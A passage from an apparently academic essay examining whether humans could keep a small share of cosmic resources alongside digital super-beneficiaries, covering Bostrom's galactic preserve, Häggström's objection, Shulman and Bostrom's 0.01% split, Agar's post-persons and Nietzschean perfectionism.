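| Whatever they can reach at a tenth of light speed | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in a million |
| Whatever they can reach at light speed | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |

Bostrom's preserve depends on travel between galaxies. According to Ord, escaping the Milky Way from our location requires a speed of about 0.2% of the speed of light. A civilization that could never go that fast might be confined to our galaxy, and reserving the galaxy for humans would then leave nothing for anyone else. It could still easily reserve a solar system for them.

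Expansion would also be slow. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies would take about 30 billion years, and reaching 99% would take about 100 billion. The share that humans used would be largest at the beginning, so the preserve could start small and grow. Humans might begin with Earth, gain the rest of the solar system once artificial minds had settled other stars, and get more of the galaxy after artificial minds had spread to other galaxies.

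Human demand could grow as well. If our energy use rose by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,600 years. So the small-share argument does not show that humans could have whatever they come to want. The argument depends on a boundary, and humans would have to keep their numbers and consumption within it, as on any finite territory.

Most of these figures assume that the expansion of space will continue to accelerate. Ord describes this as the most widely accepted model but not settled science, and says that without acceleration his limits might not apply. The same figures also assume that no other civilization has got there first. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that another civilization will not have colonized much of it by the time we arrive.

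### How value grows with resources

A small share of the resources need not be a small share of the value. It depends on how value grows as resources increase. In the earlier notation, where h is the humans' part of the resources R and E(r) is the excellence made from an amount r, the share reserved is s = h / R, and the proportion of excellence lost is

[E(R) − E(R − h)] / E(R).

This overstates the cost of a preserve, since it counts nothing that humans would achieve inside it.

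If excellence grows as resources R to the power a, reserving a share s of the resources reduces excellence by a fraction 1 − (1 − s)ᵃ, which is close to a × s when that product is small. If excellence is proportional to resources, a is 1 and the loss is s, so reserving a billionth of the resources reduces excellence by a billionth. An exponent of 2 might make sense if minds did their best work in pairs, since doubling the number of minds roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. With a = 2 and a reserve of one ten-thousandth, the loss is about 0.02%.

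| How excellence grows with R | Loss if s is one ten-thousandth | Loss if s is one billionth |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root of R | 0.005% | 0.00000005% |
| In proportion to R | 0.01% | 0.0000001% |
| As R² | 0.02% | 0.0000002% |
| As R¹⁰ | 0.1% | 0.000001% |
| Levels off long before R | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Zero until every resource is in use | 100% | 100% |

If excellence grows as a power of resources R, Rawls's doubt about diminishing returns suggests an exponent of 1 or more. But reserving the Milky Way for humans would reduce total excellence by even 1% only if the exponent were at least ten million.

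Levelling off seems more plausible for some goods on the perfectionist's list. There may be a limited number of deep facts about physics to discover. If a million galaxies were enough to discover nearly all of them, giving humans one of the other 20 billion would hardly reduce how much physics could be discovered. It is less clear that art or friendship would level off too.

If excellence instead grew exponentially, doubling with every additional galaxy, then giving up one galaxy would halve it, whether there were ten galaxies or ten billion. It is hard to think of a kind of excellence that grows this way. Brute-force search usually follows the opposite pattern. A machine that tries every setting of a row of switches has to do twice as much work for each switch added, so doubling its resources lets it handle just one more. Losing a billionth of its resources would almost never reduce the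 number of switches it could handle.

The small-share argument fails completely when a work is worth nothing without every resource. For example, if finishing a calculation would take the energy of every reachable star, leaving out even one would mean getting no answer and losing all the work's value. Such a case is logically possible, and someone who cared only about that calculation would have a reason to take that star.

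Physics makes such a work very hard to carry out, though. To bring results together in one place, a civilization has to send out ships or signals and get something back before the expansion of space makes the return impossible. Ord calculates that this works only within half the radius of the affectable universe, which is an eighth of its volume. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* reaches a similar limit using redshift, which measures how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light and is higher for more distant galaxies. A rocket could reach galaxies at a redshift of about 1.7 on a one-way trip, but only 0.65 if it had to come back.

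A work that needed constant discussion would have to be smaller still. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) shows that a colony can exchange only a limited number of messages with home unless gravity binds the two together. Gravity binds the Milky Way only to the other galaxies of the Local Group, 55 in all, but larger clusters exist elsewhere. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why alien civilizations might be lying dormant, argues that a civilization that values being connected has little more to gain once it has colonized the largest cluster it can reach. It could then build its greatest work in that cluster, where humans in the Milky Way would not obstruct it.

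If the work had to stay in the Local Group, a preserve the size of the Milky Way would take up a large share of the resources, because the Milky Way is one of the group's two main galaxies. It will also merge with Andromeda, the other main galaxy, over billions of years, which would make the boundary awkward to maintain. A solar system would again be a better choice.

A project that could not give up a single galaxy could not be delayed for long either. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable every year, so a project that needed every galaxy reachable a year ago is already impossible. Its supporters could redefine it as using whatever galaxies remain when they start, but then they would have to explain why it can be magnificent without the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion, yet would be worthless without one more.

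### A small fraction of an immense total

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still reject the preserve because of the absolute loss. The fractional loss is the share of the best attainable total that we give up, and the absolute loss is the same loss counted in lives, works or stars. Losing even a billionth of the reachable universe means losing the use of an entire galaxy.

Bostrom earlier estimated that about 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star. Using technology that engineers have at least outlined, the same star might instead power a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the computer could run 10²⁵ human minds at once. A galaxy of 200 billion stars could therefore support 2 × 10²¹ biological humans or 2 × 10³⁶ digital ones. (Torres cites a figure of 10⁴⁵ digital people per century, which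 is hundreds of millions of times higher.) Each biological human in the preserve would take the place of about a quadrillion digital ones.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Bostrom's preserve, since its inhabitants might become posthuman and use their stars far more efficiently than we would. They would still produce less pleasure than hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

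Häggström used similar numbers to argue against the preserve. He imagined Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence and choosing between a universe of pure hedonium and one that also contained the preserve. The two universes differ only in the Milky Way, so he argued that what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to whether the choice is right. With the preserve, perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive there, instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By this reasoning, choosing the preserve would be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act on our planet. Defending it because the loss is a small fraction of the total might be as misguided as justifying a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

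He admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and that he too might give in to the fractional argument in such extreme circumstances. But he objected that nobody can choose the preserve and also claim to place great weight on morality.

Part of this disagreement is about what "great weight" means. Someone who gives away 99% of a large fortune cares a good deal about the poor, even if the remaining 1% could have saved many lives. Humanity likewise shows an extraordinary commitment to morality by keeping only the preserve, if we measure commitment by how much it would be willing to give up. Häggström measures commitment by how much good it fails to do, and by that standard a rich donor who keeps a little can do worse than a poor one who gives nothing. Both measures seem reasonable, but we can judge whether the choice was right only by his.

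A more direct reply to the comparison with murder is that a murder victim already exists and loses a life, while nobody is deprived of anything if the 10⁴⁵ beings who might have filled the Milky Way are never created. This will persuade people who hold a person-affecting view, which Bostrom describes as the view that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. For them, the all-hedonium universe is the option that resembles murder, because creating it would kill everyone now alive.

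Such people might even want a large preserve. Bostrom notes that extra money does little for someone whose basic needs are met, but advanced technology could turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers. It is not clear that further gains in these would stop being worth having. On a person-affecting view, 25 stars per person might be a real benefit to people alive today.

Another reply is that events elsewhere may be relevant. Häggström assumes that we can work out the value of each region separately and add up the results. A hedonist can accept this, because on their view a pleasure in our galaxy is worth the same however many pleasures there are in others. But a perfectionist may think that a galaxy's value depends on what the others have done. If a billion galaxies have already explored every style of music, another galaxy of composers may have little to add. On this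 view, the levelling off described above reduces the absolute loss as well as the fractional one.

How far this reply goes depends on what else the perfectionist values. Bostrom considered views on which diversity is part of the good and a growing population adds less and less diversity. He argued that leaving resources unused would still be an enormous loss if at least one significant part of the good kept adding up. A perfectionist who values knowledge and art but also thinks that every happy life makes the world better would still have to count the happy lives those resources could have supported.

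People who believe that killing is wrong whatever it achieves do not need to calculate what fraction of the universe humanity would use. They will reject a universe of pure hedonium even if preserving humanity prevents 10⁴⁵ potential lives. But a rule against killing protects the people alive at the time more clearly than it protects their claim to a galaxy. If they could live just as well in one solar system, the rule would not entitle them to the other 200 billion stars.

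Total utilitarians, who also count possible people, are harder to satisfy, but even for them proportions are often more useful than absolute numbers. Bostrom estimates that delaying the colonization of our local supercluster by one second loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Yet he told utilitarians to concentrate on safety rather than speed, because reducing the risk of failing altogether by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

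Ord (2020) gives similar advice in *The precipice*. We lose about one part in five billion of our potential each year, and he writes that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the whole project safer, faster or better by more than one part in five billion, because the improvement would apply to every galaxy we reach. By the same reasoning, reserving the Milky Way would lose about as much of our potential as waiting five years. If the preserve made success even a billionth more likely, perhaps because people who kept their homes had less reason to resist, a total utilitarian should support it.

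This reply works only if there is a risk that the preserve would reduce. Häggström's example has no such risk, because the programmer knows that both plans will work and only has to choose between them. A total utilitarian in that position would have to choose the universe without us. Reserving a single solar system instead of a galaxy would cut the loss by a factor of 200 billion, but its star could still power 10²⁵ minds in place of ten billion people.

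## Shulman and Bostrom's split of 99.99 percent to 0.01 percent

Bostrom's galactic preserve gave humans a region of space. Six years after *Superintelligence*, he and Carl Shulman considered a different compromise, in which humans would get one ten-thousandth of all resources and the rest would go to digital minds that could benefit from them far more. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so the human share would eventually come to about two million. That is much more than humans would get under Bostrom's original plan, but ensuring that they could keep it would be harder than granting it.

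### Minds that gain more from less

A super-beneficiary is a being that would get more well-being than any human from the same resources, such as a unit of energy. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish it from a super-patient, a being with superhuman moral status, whose headache would matter more than yours even if both hurt equally. Many philosophers doubt that anything could have a higher moral status than a human, so Shulman and Bostrom rely mostly on super-beneficiaries.

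They describe nine routes to superhuman welfare, of which four matter most here. One is a low cost of living. Houses and vehicles cost more than their virtual equivalents, and a digital mind need not suffer from bad weather, disease or ageing. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that running a digital mind would cost less than keeping a human alive. Bostrom's older estimate of how many digital minds a star could power suggests that it would eventually be cheaper, but that estimate assumes planet-sized computers, so it is no guide to costs in the early years.

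Speed is another route. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with human abilities could perhaps think thousands or even millions of times faster than we do. At a thousand times our speed, it would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom think we should count the subjective years. At first, doubling the hardware would roughly double the speed, so the benefit would grow almost in proportion to the spending. Returns would fall only as speeds approached the limits of the technology.

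Digital minds could also reproduce by copying, as fast as anyone could supply the hardware. Population growth that would take humans centuries might take a fraction of one lifetime. Owners might routinely delete outdated minds to run newer versions on the same machines. Enormous numbers of minds would then die young, although they could have lived for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this might give such minds an especially strong claim to resources for extending their lives.

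But as the forum critic points out, copying makes minds more numerous without making them more efficient. A million copies of a mind exactly as efficient as a human would together have a million times one human's claim, but moving energy from humans to the copies would not increase total well-being. Copying produces something like Nozick's monster only when combined with another advantage, such as speed or low resource needs. It can still cause problems on its own wherever people share things equally per head.

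The remaining route, and the one a perfectionist cares about most, is through objective goods. Besides superhuman virtue and friendship, Shulman and Bostrom discuss achievement. According to the philosophers Hurka and Tasioulas, the best achievements involve reaching difficult goals through plans that divide into smaller plans, which divide again. A digital "super-achiever" could pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation or getting distracted.

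The forum critic wonders whether such a mind would live well. If a good life needs a balance of different goods, a mind that never tired of proving theorems might have a worse life than ours, since boredom is partly what leads us to do other things. Designers could presumably make it restless enough to have friends as well, though it would then prove fewer theorems. A perfectionist who values the theorems themselves, whoever proves them, might not think the mind needed friends.

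### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources. They put numbers only on the split.

| Policy | For a total utilitarian | From an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Far below the best | The best |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | The best | Disastrous |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps 90% as good as the best, or more |

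The utilitarian reaches this score by assuming that well-being is proportional to resources and by leaving out any well-being humans get from their share. A perfectionist would usually reach about the same figure for excellence, as with the galactic preserve.

The human score needs more support. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds would make possible an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's, so even a tiny share would be an immense fortune. The forum critic observes that this doesn't explain why a tiny share would be nearly as good as the whole. The missing premise is presumably that extra wealth benefits people less the more they already have. The critic adds that Bostrom had been sceptical of this premise in *Astronomical Waste*, though this isn't an outright contradiction, since he and Shulman say only that the split *may* be 90% as desirable.

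### Is a ten-thousandth nearly as good as everything?

A simple model can test the claim. Suppose humanity's well-being grows with the logarithm of its wealth, which means that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Count from today, so that present wealth scores zero, ten times present wealth scores 1 and a hundred times scores 2. If the total wealth available is W times today's, then owning all of it scores log₁₀(W). A share of one ten-thousandth is four tenfold steps lower, so it scores log₁₀(W) − 4. As a proportion of the maximum, the split is worth

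1 − 4 / log₁₀(W).

With W at 10³⁰, humans would get 26 of the 30 possible steps, or about 87%. They would reach 90% only when W was 10⁴⁰. The reachable universe gives out about 3 × 10³³ times as much power as humanity now uses. If wealth were simply energy, humans would get about 88% even with every reachable galaxy in use, and the claim would narrowly fail. It could still succeed if better technology produced more wealth from each unit of energy.

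Other assumptions about how well-being grows give very different results.

| How well-being grows with wealth | W = 10¹⁰ | W = 10³⁰ | W = 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to wealth | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| As the square root of wealth | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| As the logarithm of wealth | 60% | 87% | 90% |
| Halfway to its ceiling at a thousand times today's wealth | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

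The claim holds if a modest fortune is enough to bring human well-being close to its maximum. It is roughly right on the logarithmic model, and badly wrong if well-being rises in proportion to wealth. That last possibility may be more plausible for uploaded humans than for biological ones, who can consume only so much. Shulman and Bostrom think uploaded humans might enjoy some of the same advantages as digital minds, and anyone who could buy a thousand years of experience for a thousand times the price of one year could benefit from more than 0.01%. Physical limits on speed would eventually constrain even them.

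The score also depends on which outcome we count as zero. Today's wealth is a sensible zero if the worst that could happen is that nothing changes. If the alternative is that super-beneficiaries take everything, zero should be extinction, and being alive already counts for something. Suppose that living as people do now, compared with not living at all, is worth as much as ten tenfold increases in wealth. Then with W at 10³⁰, owning everything scores 40 and the split scores 36, which is 90% as much.

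On any of these curves, total wealth must reach at least ten thousand times today's level before a 0.01% share leaves humans as rich as they are now. If the economy grew only a thousandfold, humans would have a tenth of what they have now. Because Shiller's artificial creatures are confined to one planet, they could not adopt this split without impoverishing humans.

### Why both sides might agree in advance

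The exact score matters less than it seems to, because nobody knows who would win a contest for all the resources. Suppose that without an agreement humans get everything with probability p, and super-beneficiaries get everything otherwise. Someone who cares only about humans and scores the split at 90% should prefer it to the gamble whenever p is below 90%. A total utilitarian should prefer it unless p is below 0.01%. Both should therefore accept the split for any p between 0.01% and 90%, or between 0.01% and 60% if the human score were only 60%.

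Shulman and Bostrom also recommend the split as a hedge against moral error. A person who thinks that super-beneficiaries should probably have everything might be mistaken, and reserving 0.01% for humans gives up very little to avoid wiping out humanity for no good reason. How well this works depends on how one handles moral uncertainty. If we multiply each theory's stakes by our confidence in it, a theory with astronomical stakes can outweigh the others even when we think it is very unlikely, and then the last 0.01% will go to the super-beneficiaries as well. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans. One way to get this result would be to give each moral theory limited influence, in proportion to our confidence in it, so that the theory with the largest stakes doesn't determine the whole allocation.

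The same policy suits a society whose members disagree, since nearly everyone gets nearly all of what they want. It would also help to avoid a fight, and avoiding one could be worth more to a utilitarian than the resources given up, as with the galactic preserve.

Shulman and Bostrom want an agreement to include limits on the ability to mass-produce suffering, even if those limits leave humans somewhat worse off. A technology that can make superhumanly good lives might also make superhumanly bad ones, and almost every moral view gives us a reason to prevent those.

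### Keeping the split afterwards

Most of these reasons weaken once the super-beneficiaries exist. They no longer need insurance against humans taking everything, and they might have nothing to fear from a fight. They also never agreed to the original bargain, which was between humans who disagreed about what future to build. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it is easy to describe a future in which both groups do well, but much harder to stop one from trampling the other later.

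Humans could lose their share without anyone acting unjustly. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies might keep making digital workers until another worker's wages would barely cover its costs. Those wages could be too low for a human to live on, so people might depend on a basic income. Suppose a government can afford to pay ten billion humans twice what they need to survive. If ten billion digital minds join on equal terms, everyone gets bare subsistence. If the digital population then doubles ten more times while the budget stays the same, each recipient gets about a five-hundredth of what a human needs. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most from it would be even worse for humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might sustain a digital mind for a year.

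The forum critic replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more help, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. A government could likewise pay humans more because their bodies cost more to maintain. This seems right about discrimination, but enough digital minds could still exhaust the budget, however little each one needed. If each had a vote, they could also outvote humans and rewrite the property laws.

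So the split needs limits on copying, which looks like a restriction of reproductive liberty. Shulman and Bostrom test such limits by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely regulate the machine. Parents might have to deposit enough money to support each child, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with their duplicates.

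The same test would limit humans too. With W at 10³⁰, their share would be 10²⁶ times today's wealth, but if the human population grew by 1% a year, wealth per person would fall back to today's level in about 6,000 years. The voting rule is harder to apply to a mind that a company designs from scratch, because a company has no vote to share with it.

Shulman and Bostrom offer two principles for judging any special treatment of humans. Under the first, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the second, the same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence. The forum critic thinks "substrate non-discrimination" is a misleading name for the first principle, because someone who believed that only biological neurons could produce consciousness could accept the principle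 and still deny that any digital mind has interests.

Giving humans a privileged share is difficult to justify while respecting these principles. Some contractarians, who base morality on what parties would agree to, might say that humans deserve a large share if they hold most of the power when the agreement is made. But this argument entitles humans to that share only while they stay powerful. Perhaps a species may favour its own members, as states favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar reasoning to defend racial supremacy. We might instead owe more to members of our own communities, but these would include digital administrators and personal assistants, who may be closer to us than distant strangers.

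They also compare humans to minorities we protect at some expense, namely the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The elderly and the disabled have a claim based on need, which would certainly justify keeping humans alive and comfortable, but not giving them 10²⁶ times today's wealth. The royal family may be the closer comparison, since its position depends more on inheritance and public consent than on need.

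A small share for a group can also be a very large share for each member. If ten billion humans own 0.01% of everything, each has more than the average digital mind once there are more than about 10¹⁴ digital minds. With 10²⁵, the number Bostrom thought a single star could support, each human would have a hundred billion times as much. This is compatible with the two principles, since beings of equal status can own different amounts. But a digital mind facing deletion for lack of a little electricity might understandably resent it.

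Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. This raises the question of whether humans may choose another mind's preferences to secure its consent. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural starting point that its parents could leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that an engineered child might suffer from a conflict between its implanted and deeper wishes, which a well-designed digital mind could avoid.

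The second difference removes one way engineering might harm the mind. The first seems less helpful, because programmers who must choose some preferences for a digital mind need not choose ones that benefit themselves. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the digital minds were free to reconsider and change it, but then humans would be less secure.

### Agar's case for never creating them

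The philosopher Nicholas Agar would avoid these problems by not creating such beings. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, he opposed "radical enhancement", which would take people far beyond present human abilities, because experiences that humans rightly value may have no value for another species. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar distinguishes racism and sexism, which harm people who exist, from a "mere existential prejudice" against beings who don't exist yet.

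*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a commentary on the book, finds that Agar relies heavily on the precautionary principle, under which supporters of radical enhancement must show that it won't turn out very badly if there is some chance that it would. The commentary replies that the principle means little without specifying how bad the outcome has to be, how good the evidence for it is and what to do about it. Supporters of super-beneficiaries could also use the principle. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on many views that value good new lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would itself be an existential catastrophe.

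Agar (2012) makes a more detailed case in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, arguing that there could be "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary or "mere" persons. Shulman and Bostrom call these super-patients. We already recognize three levels of status: rocks have none, sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, which on one common view is what makes somebody a person, has no obvious upper limit. Agar thinks there is probably a level above ours, even if we aren't clever enough to describe it, but he concedes that three examples are not many to generalize from.

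Agar then assumes that post-persons would always treat us exactly as we deserved. This makes his argument more troubling than one about cruel machines, because he thinks we might deserve rather little. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few persons in a supreme emergency, for example by sending power plant workers to their deaths to save a town from a nuclear accident. But we don't allow lethal experiments on persons just because others would benefit greatly, a situation Agar calls a supreme opportunity, though we do allow them on monkeys. If persons are safe from such experiments only because nobody has a higher status, creating post-persons would take that safety away.

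Agar supports this with the way we treat beings below us. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we experiment on rhesus monkeys to help human patients. But monkeys both have a lower status than we do and, on Agar's account, are incapable of practical reason, so we cannot tell from our treatment of them which difference makes the experiments permissible. If persons are protected because they can reason, they would keep that protection even if someone who reasons better arrived.

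Agar also doubts that post-persons would compensate us. Monkeys have helped research into Parkinson's disease, yet no hospital would treat a monkey with the disease before its human patients. Once post-persons existed, their needs would rightly come before ours. But we have no duty to create them, so we can avoid the problem by not doing so.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that the monkeys are a poor guide to how we would fare, because humans often mistreat animals and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. A better guide would be how animals would fare among humans who always treated them as morality requires, and such humans might owe them a great deal of compensation. He adds that creating post-persons could be justified even if it left us worse off, because their own lives might be extremely good. He imagines a god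 deciding whether to add persons to a world of animals. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but Douglas thinks it is far from clear that the god should leave the persons out.

*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'? (2013)* likewise objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons. The criticism is fair if Agar wants to show that creating post-persons would be bad from every point of view. It is less damaging if he only wants to give humans a reason to refuse, which is how Shulman and Bostrom describe his earlier argument. Douglas's point about good lives wouldn't reassure the animals either.

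Near the end of his paper, Agar allows that mere persons might be safe if technology produced enough abundance to satisfy everyone's interests at once. Shulman and Bostrom's split assumes this kind of abundance, and if the split lasted, it would provide the compensation that Agar thinks we would not get. But a share of the resources would protect humans better against poverty than against being used by post-persons. A post-person with a million galaxies might still want a human brain to study. Abundance would help indirectly by making it easier to grow a substitute or pay a volunteer.

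### How soon super-beneficiaries might matter

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides some evidence about timing. It reports a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. For one question, respondents assumed that someone creates the first digital mind, a conscious machine-learning system, by 2040. They then estimated how much of all digital welfare ten years later would come from minds with more than a thousand times a typical human's capacity for welfare.

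The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%. Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years or make money from them, and some thought it meaningless to say that one mind had a thousand times the welfare capacity of another. Those who gave higher figures mentioned faster hardware, the absence of a clear upper limit and the possibility that utilitarians would build super-beneficiaries on purpose.

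Even a low figure allows for a few super-beneficiaries. If one digital mind in ten thousand had a thousand times the capacity of the others, and welfare were proportional to capacity, it would have about 9% of the total welfare. The survey also covers only the first ten years, while Shulman and Bostrom write about mature technology. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds likely or important, which makes the scepticism about super-beneficiaries more striking.

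The same respondents expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Their median estimates suggest that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. If so, the difficulties with stipends and votes would arrive well before any super-beneficiary, and probably before the economy was ten thousand times its present size. A fixed share of 0.01% would be a terrible deal for humans at that stage. If total wealth were ten times today's, humans would need a tenth of it just to keep what they have now. Their share could safely fall to 0.01% only after the economy had grown another thousandfold.

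## The perfectionist monster that accepts no loss, however slight

A total utilitarian can accept Shulman and Bostrom's split because it gives up only one ten-thousandth of the best attainable total. Some perfectionists could not reason this way. Suppose somebody ranks outcomes first by the highest excellence in them, H, and considers everything else, L, only to break exact ties in H. L includes pleasure, friendship, modest achievements and ordinary human lives.

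On this two-level ranking, a future in which H is 1,000,000 and there are no humans is better than one in which H is 999,999 and ten billion people live well for a billion years. Adding a trillion more happy people to the second future would not change the ranking, because L matters only when H is tied.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call one attribute of an outcome superior to another, relative to a given starting point, if any improvement in the first is better than any change in the second. The two-level ranking requires H to be superior to L from every starting point, so the millionth masterpiece takes priority over any change in L, just as the first does.

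If every star's worth of excellence had infinite value, humans could take one star without reducing the total, which would still be infinite. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make the related point that if one superior object has infinite value, it is difficult to see how two could be worth more. A lexical ranking avoids this problem because excellence can rise and fall by finite amounts and still take priority.

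### Nietzsche's few

The closest human precedent for the two-level ranking is in Nietzsche, at least as some interpreters read him. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, the Portuguese translation of his 2007 essay, argues that for Nietzsche the value of a society depends only on the excellence of its few most perfect members. Hurka calls this principle maximax, in contrast to Rawls's maximin, which requires society to do as much as possible for its worst-off members. Maximax favours inequality on almost any assumptions about people's abilities. Under it, even if everyone were equally talented, a society would do best to pick a few people arbitrarily and direct all its energies to them, because that would raise the highest achievement furthest.

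Nietzsche wrote that a healthy aristocracy accepts "with a good conscience the sacrifice of untold human beings". In another passage that Hurka quotes, Nietzsche wrote that justice first requires people in decline to take as little space, strength and sunlight as possible from those who have turned out well.

Hurka distinguishes a simple form of maximax from a lexical one. On the lexical form, society does all it can for the best people, then for the next best, and so on down. On the simple form, only the best count, so it makes no difference how anyone else does, even once the best have developed as far as they can. Hurka thinks the simple form is truer to Nietzsche, who seems to give the achievements of lesser people no value. The two-level ranking is closer to the lexical form, so Hurka's Nietzsche is harsher than the perfectionist monster in that he would have no reason to help ordinary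 people even with resources that nobody else could use.

*Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) argues that Nietzsche's texts don't support Hurka's reading, in which everyone has the same goal of maximizing the perfection of the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy* does find a consequentialist perfectionism in him, but adds that he was an anti-realist about value, meaning he denied there are objective facts about what is good. If so, he recognized no objectively correct ranking that could require anyone to make way for their betters.

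Nietzsche's interpreters also disagree about what happens to everyone else. Huddleston (2014), in *Consecration to Culture*, quotes Brian Leiter, who finds the idea that all people have equal worth "simply absent in Nietzsche's work". Leiter thinks that, for Nietzsche, conventional morality serves the interests of "lower men" by protecting and comforting them. Huddleston accepts that they benefit in some ways but denies that it is in their best interest. On his reading, people have no innate dignity but can earn it by contributing to culture, directly or indirectly. On this view, a serf labouring on Chartres Cathedral, or a servant sweeping Beethoven's floor, has a better life than a comfortable person in a culture that makes nothing great. Ordinary people would then flourish because of the excellence above them, and much of the conflict between H and human lives would disappear.

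The perfectionist monster might return with artificial minds. Beethoven needed somebody to sweep the floor, but a superhuman composer with its own robots would not. If people earn their worth by serving the highest culture, they lose their dignity along with their jobs when that culture no longer needs them. Huddleston's Nietzsche still has something to offer them. In a late passage, Nietzsche calls it the exceptional person's "duty" to treat mediocre people more tenderly than himself and his peers. Huddleston also describes culture as a form of life in which, ideally, everyone can take part, and people might do so without being useful.

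### Strict priority and strong priority

Philosophers who gave one good strict priority over another mostly put virtue above pleasure, as W. D. Ross did. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz trace the idea back at least to the 18th-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who thought a short exercise of virtue incomparably more valuable than the most lasting sensual pleasure. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano found it even earlier, in Pascal. John Henry Newman made a similar claim about sin and pain. Hastings Rashdall's 1907 version had what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call "a racist twist", which shows how easily ranking goods can lead to ranking people.

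Some better-known modern examples claim only weak superiority, the view that *enough* of a higher good beats any amount of a lower one, rather than strict priority. Parfit thought that a hundred years of extremely high quality, which he called the Century of Ecstasy, would be better than even an endless life whose only pleasures were muzak and potatoes. James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, similarly held that fifty years at a very high level outrank any number of years barely worth living.

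Suppose, for example, that L can add at most 100 to the value of H, however many people there are. An H of 101 then outranks any amount of L, as in Griffin's and Parfit's examples. But a future with an H of 1,000,000 and no humans is worth less than one with an H of 999,999 and humans whose lives add 90, which is worth 1,000,089. So although H has a strong priority, the better future is the one in which humans get their star.

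Robertson (2016), in *Nietzsche and Value*, describes Nietzsche's ideal as valuing the highest human excellences "above all else". This could mean strict priority, but it could also allow giving up a little of the highest excellence for a great deal of something else. Robertson separates excellence, meaning great works, from flourishing, which requires a unified mind and goals that suit one's own potential. A human could flourish in this sense beside any number of superior minds. Clear defenses of strict priority for superhuman achievement over human lives are hard to find, but if the small-share argument fails anywhere, it should fail against that view.

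### If every star adds something

If H rises with every unit of resources, the two-level ranking rules out any human share, even a single solar system, which takes only about one part in 10²⁰ of the reachable universe's power.

Hurka offers a measure of excellence that would keep rising in this way. He thinks Nietzsche valued far-reaching, dominant goals with many smaller goals organized under them. In his model, each goal a person achieves is worth one point, plus one for every goal that serves it, directly or indirectly. Seven unconnected goals are worth 7 in total. If six of them directly serve the seventh, the total is 13. If two goals serve the top one, and two more serve each of those, the total is 17, because the four at the bottom are worth 1 each, the two in the middle 3 each and the top one 7.

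An eighth goal placed under one of the bottom goals adds one point for itself and one for each of the three goals above it, raising the total to 21. Hurka warns against taking the model literally, but on any measure like this, a resource that makes one more useful step possible improves the whole project. Nietzsche also admired goals that shape the lives of millions of people over a very long time. That might give a Nietzschean superintelligence a reason to keep humans around, though not for their benefit.

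When H can always rise, the perfectionist may say that human lives have value, but dropping L from the theory would not change any decision. Under the same rule, even a superhuman composer that took an afternoon off, or kept a moon because it was fond of it, would be wasting resources that could have raised H. Perfectionists might not see this as a problem. Hurka thinks excellence calls for maximizing in a way that pleasure does not, and cites the "faster" in the Olympic motto as an example.

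Excellence might rise only in steps, just as a proof is either complete or incomplete. Suppose each further masterpiece takes the power of a billion stars. Unless the number of reachable stars is an exact multiple of a billion, some will be left over, and humans can live around one of them without reducing the number of masterpieces. If nobody knows how many will be left over, reserving one star has about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a masterpiece.

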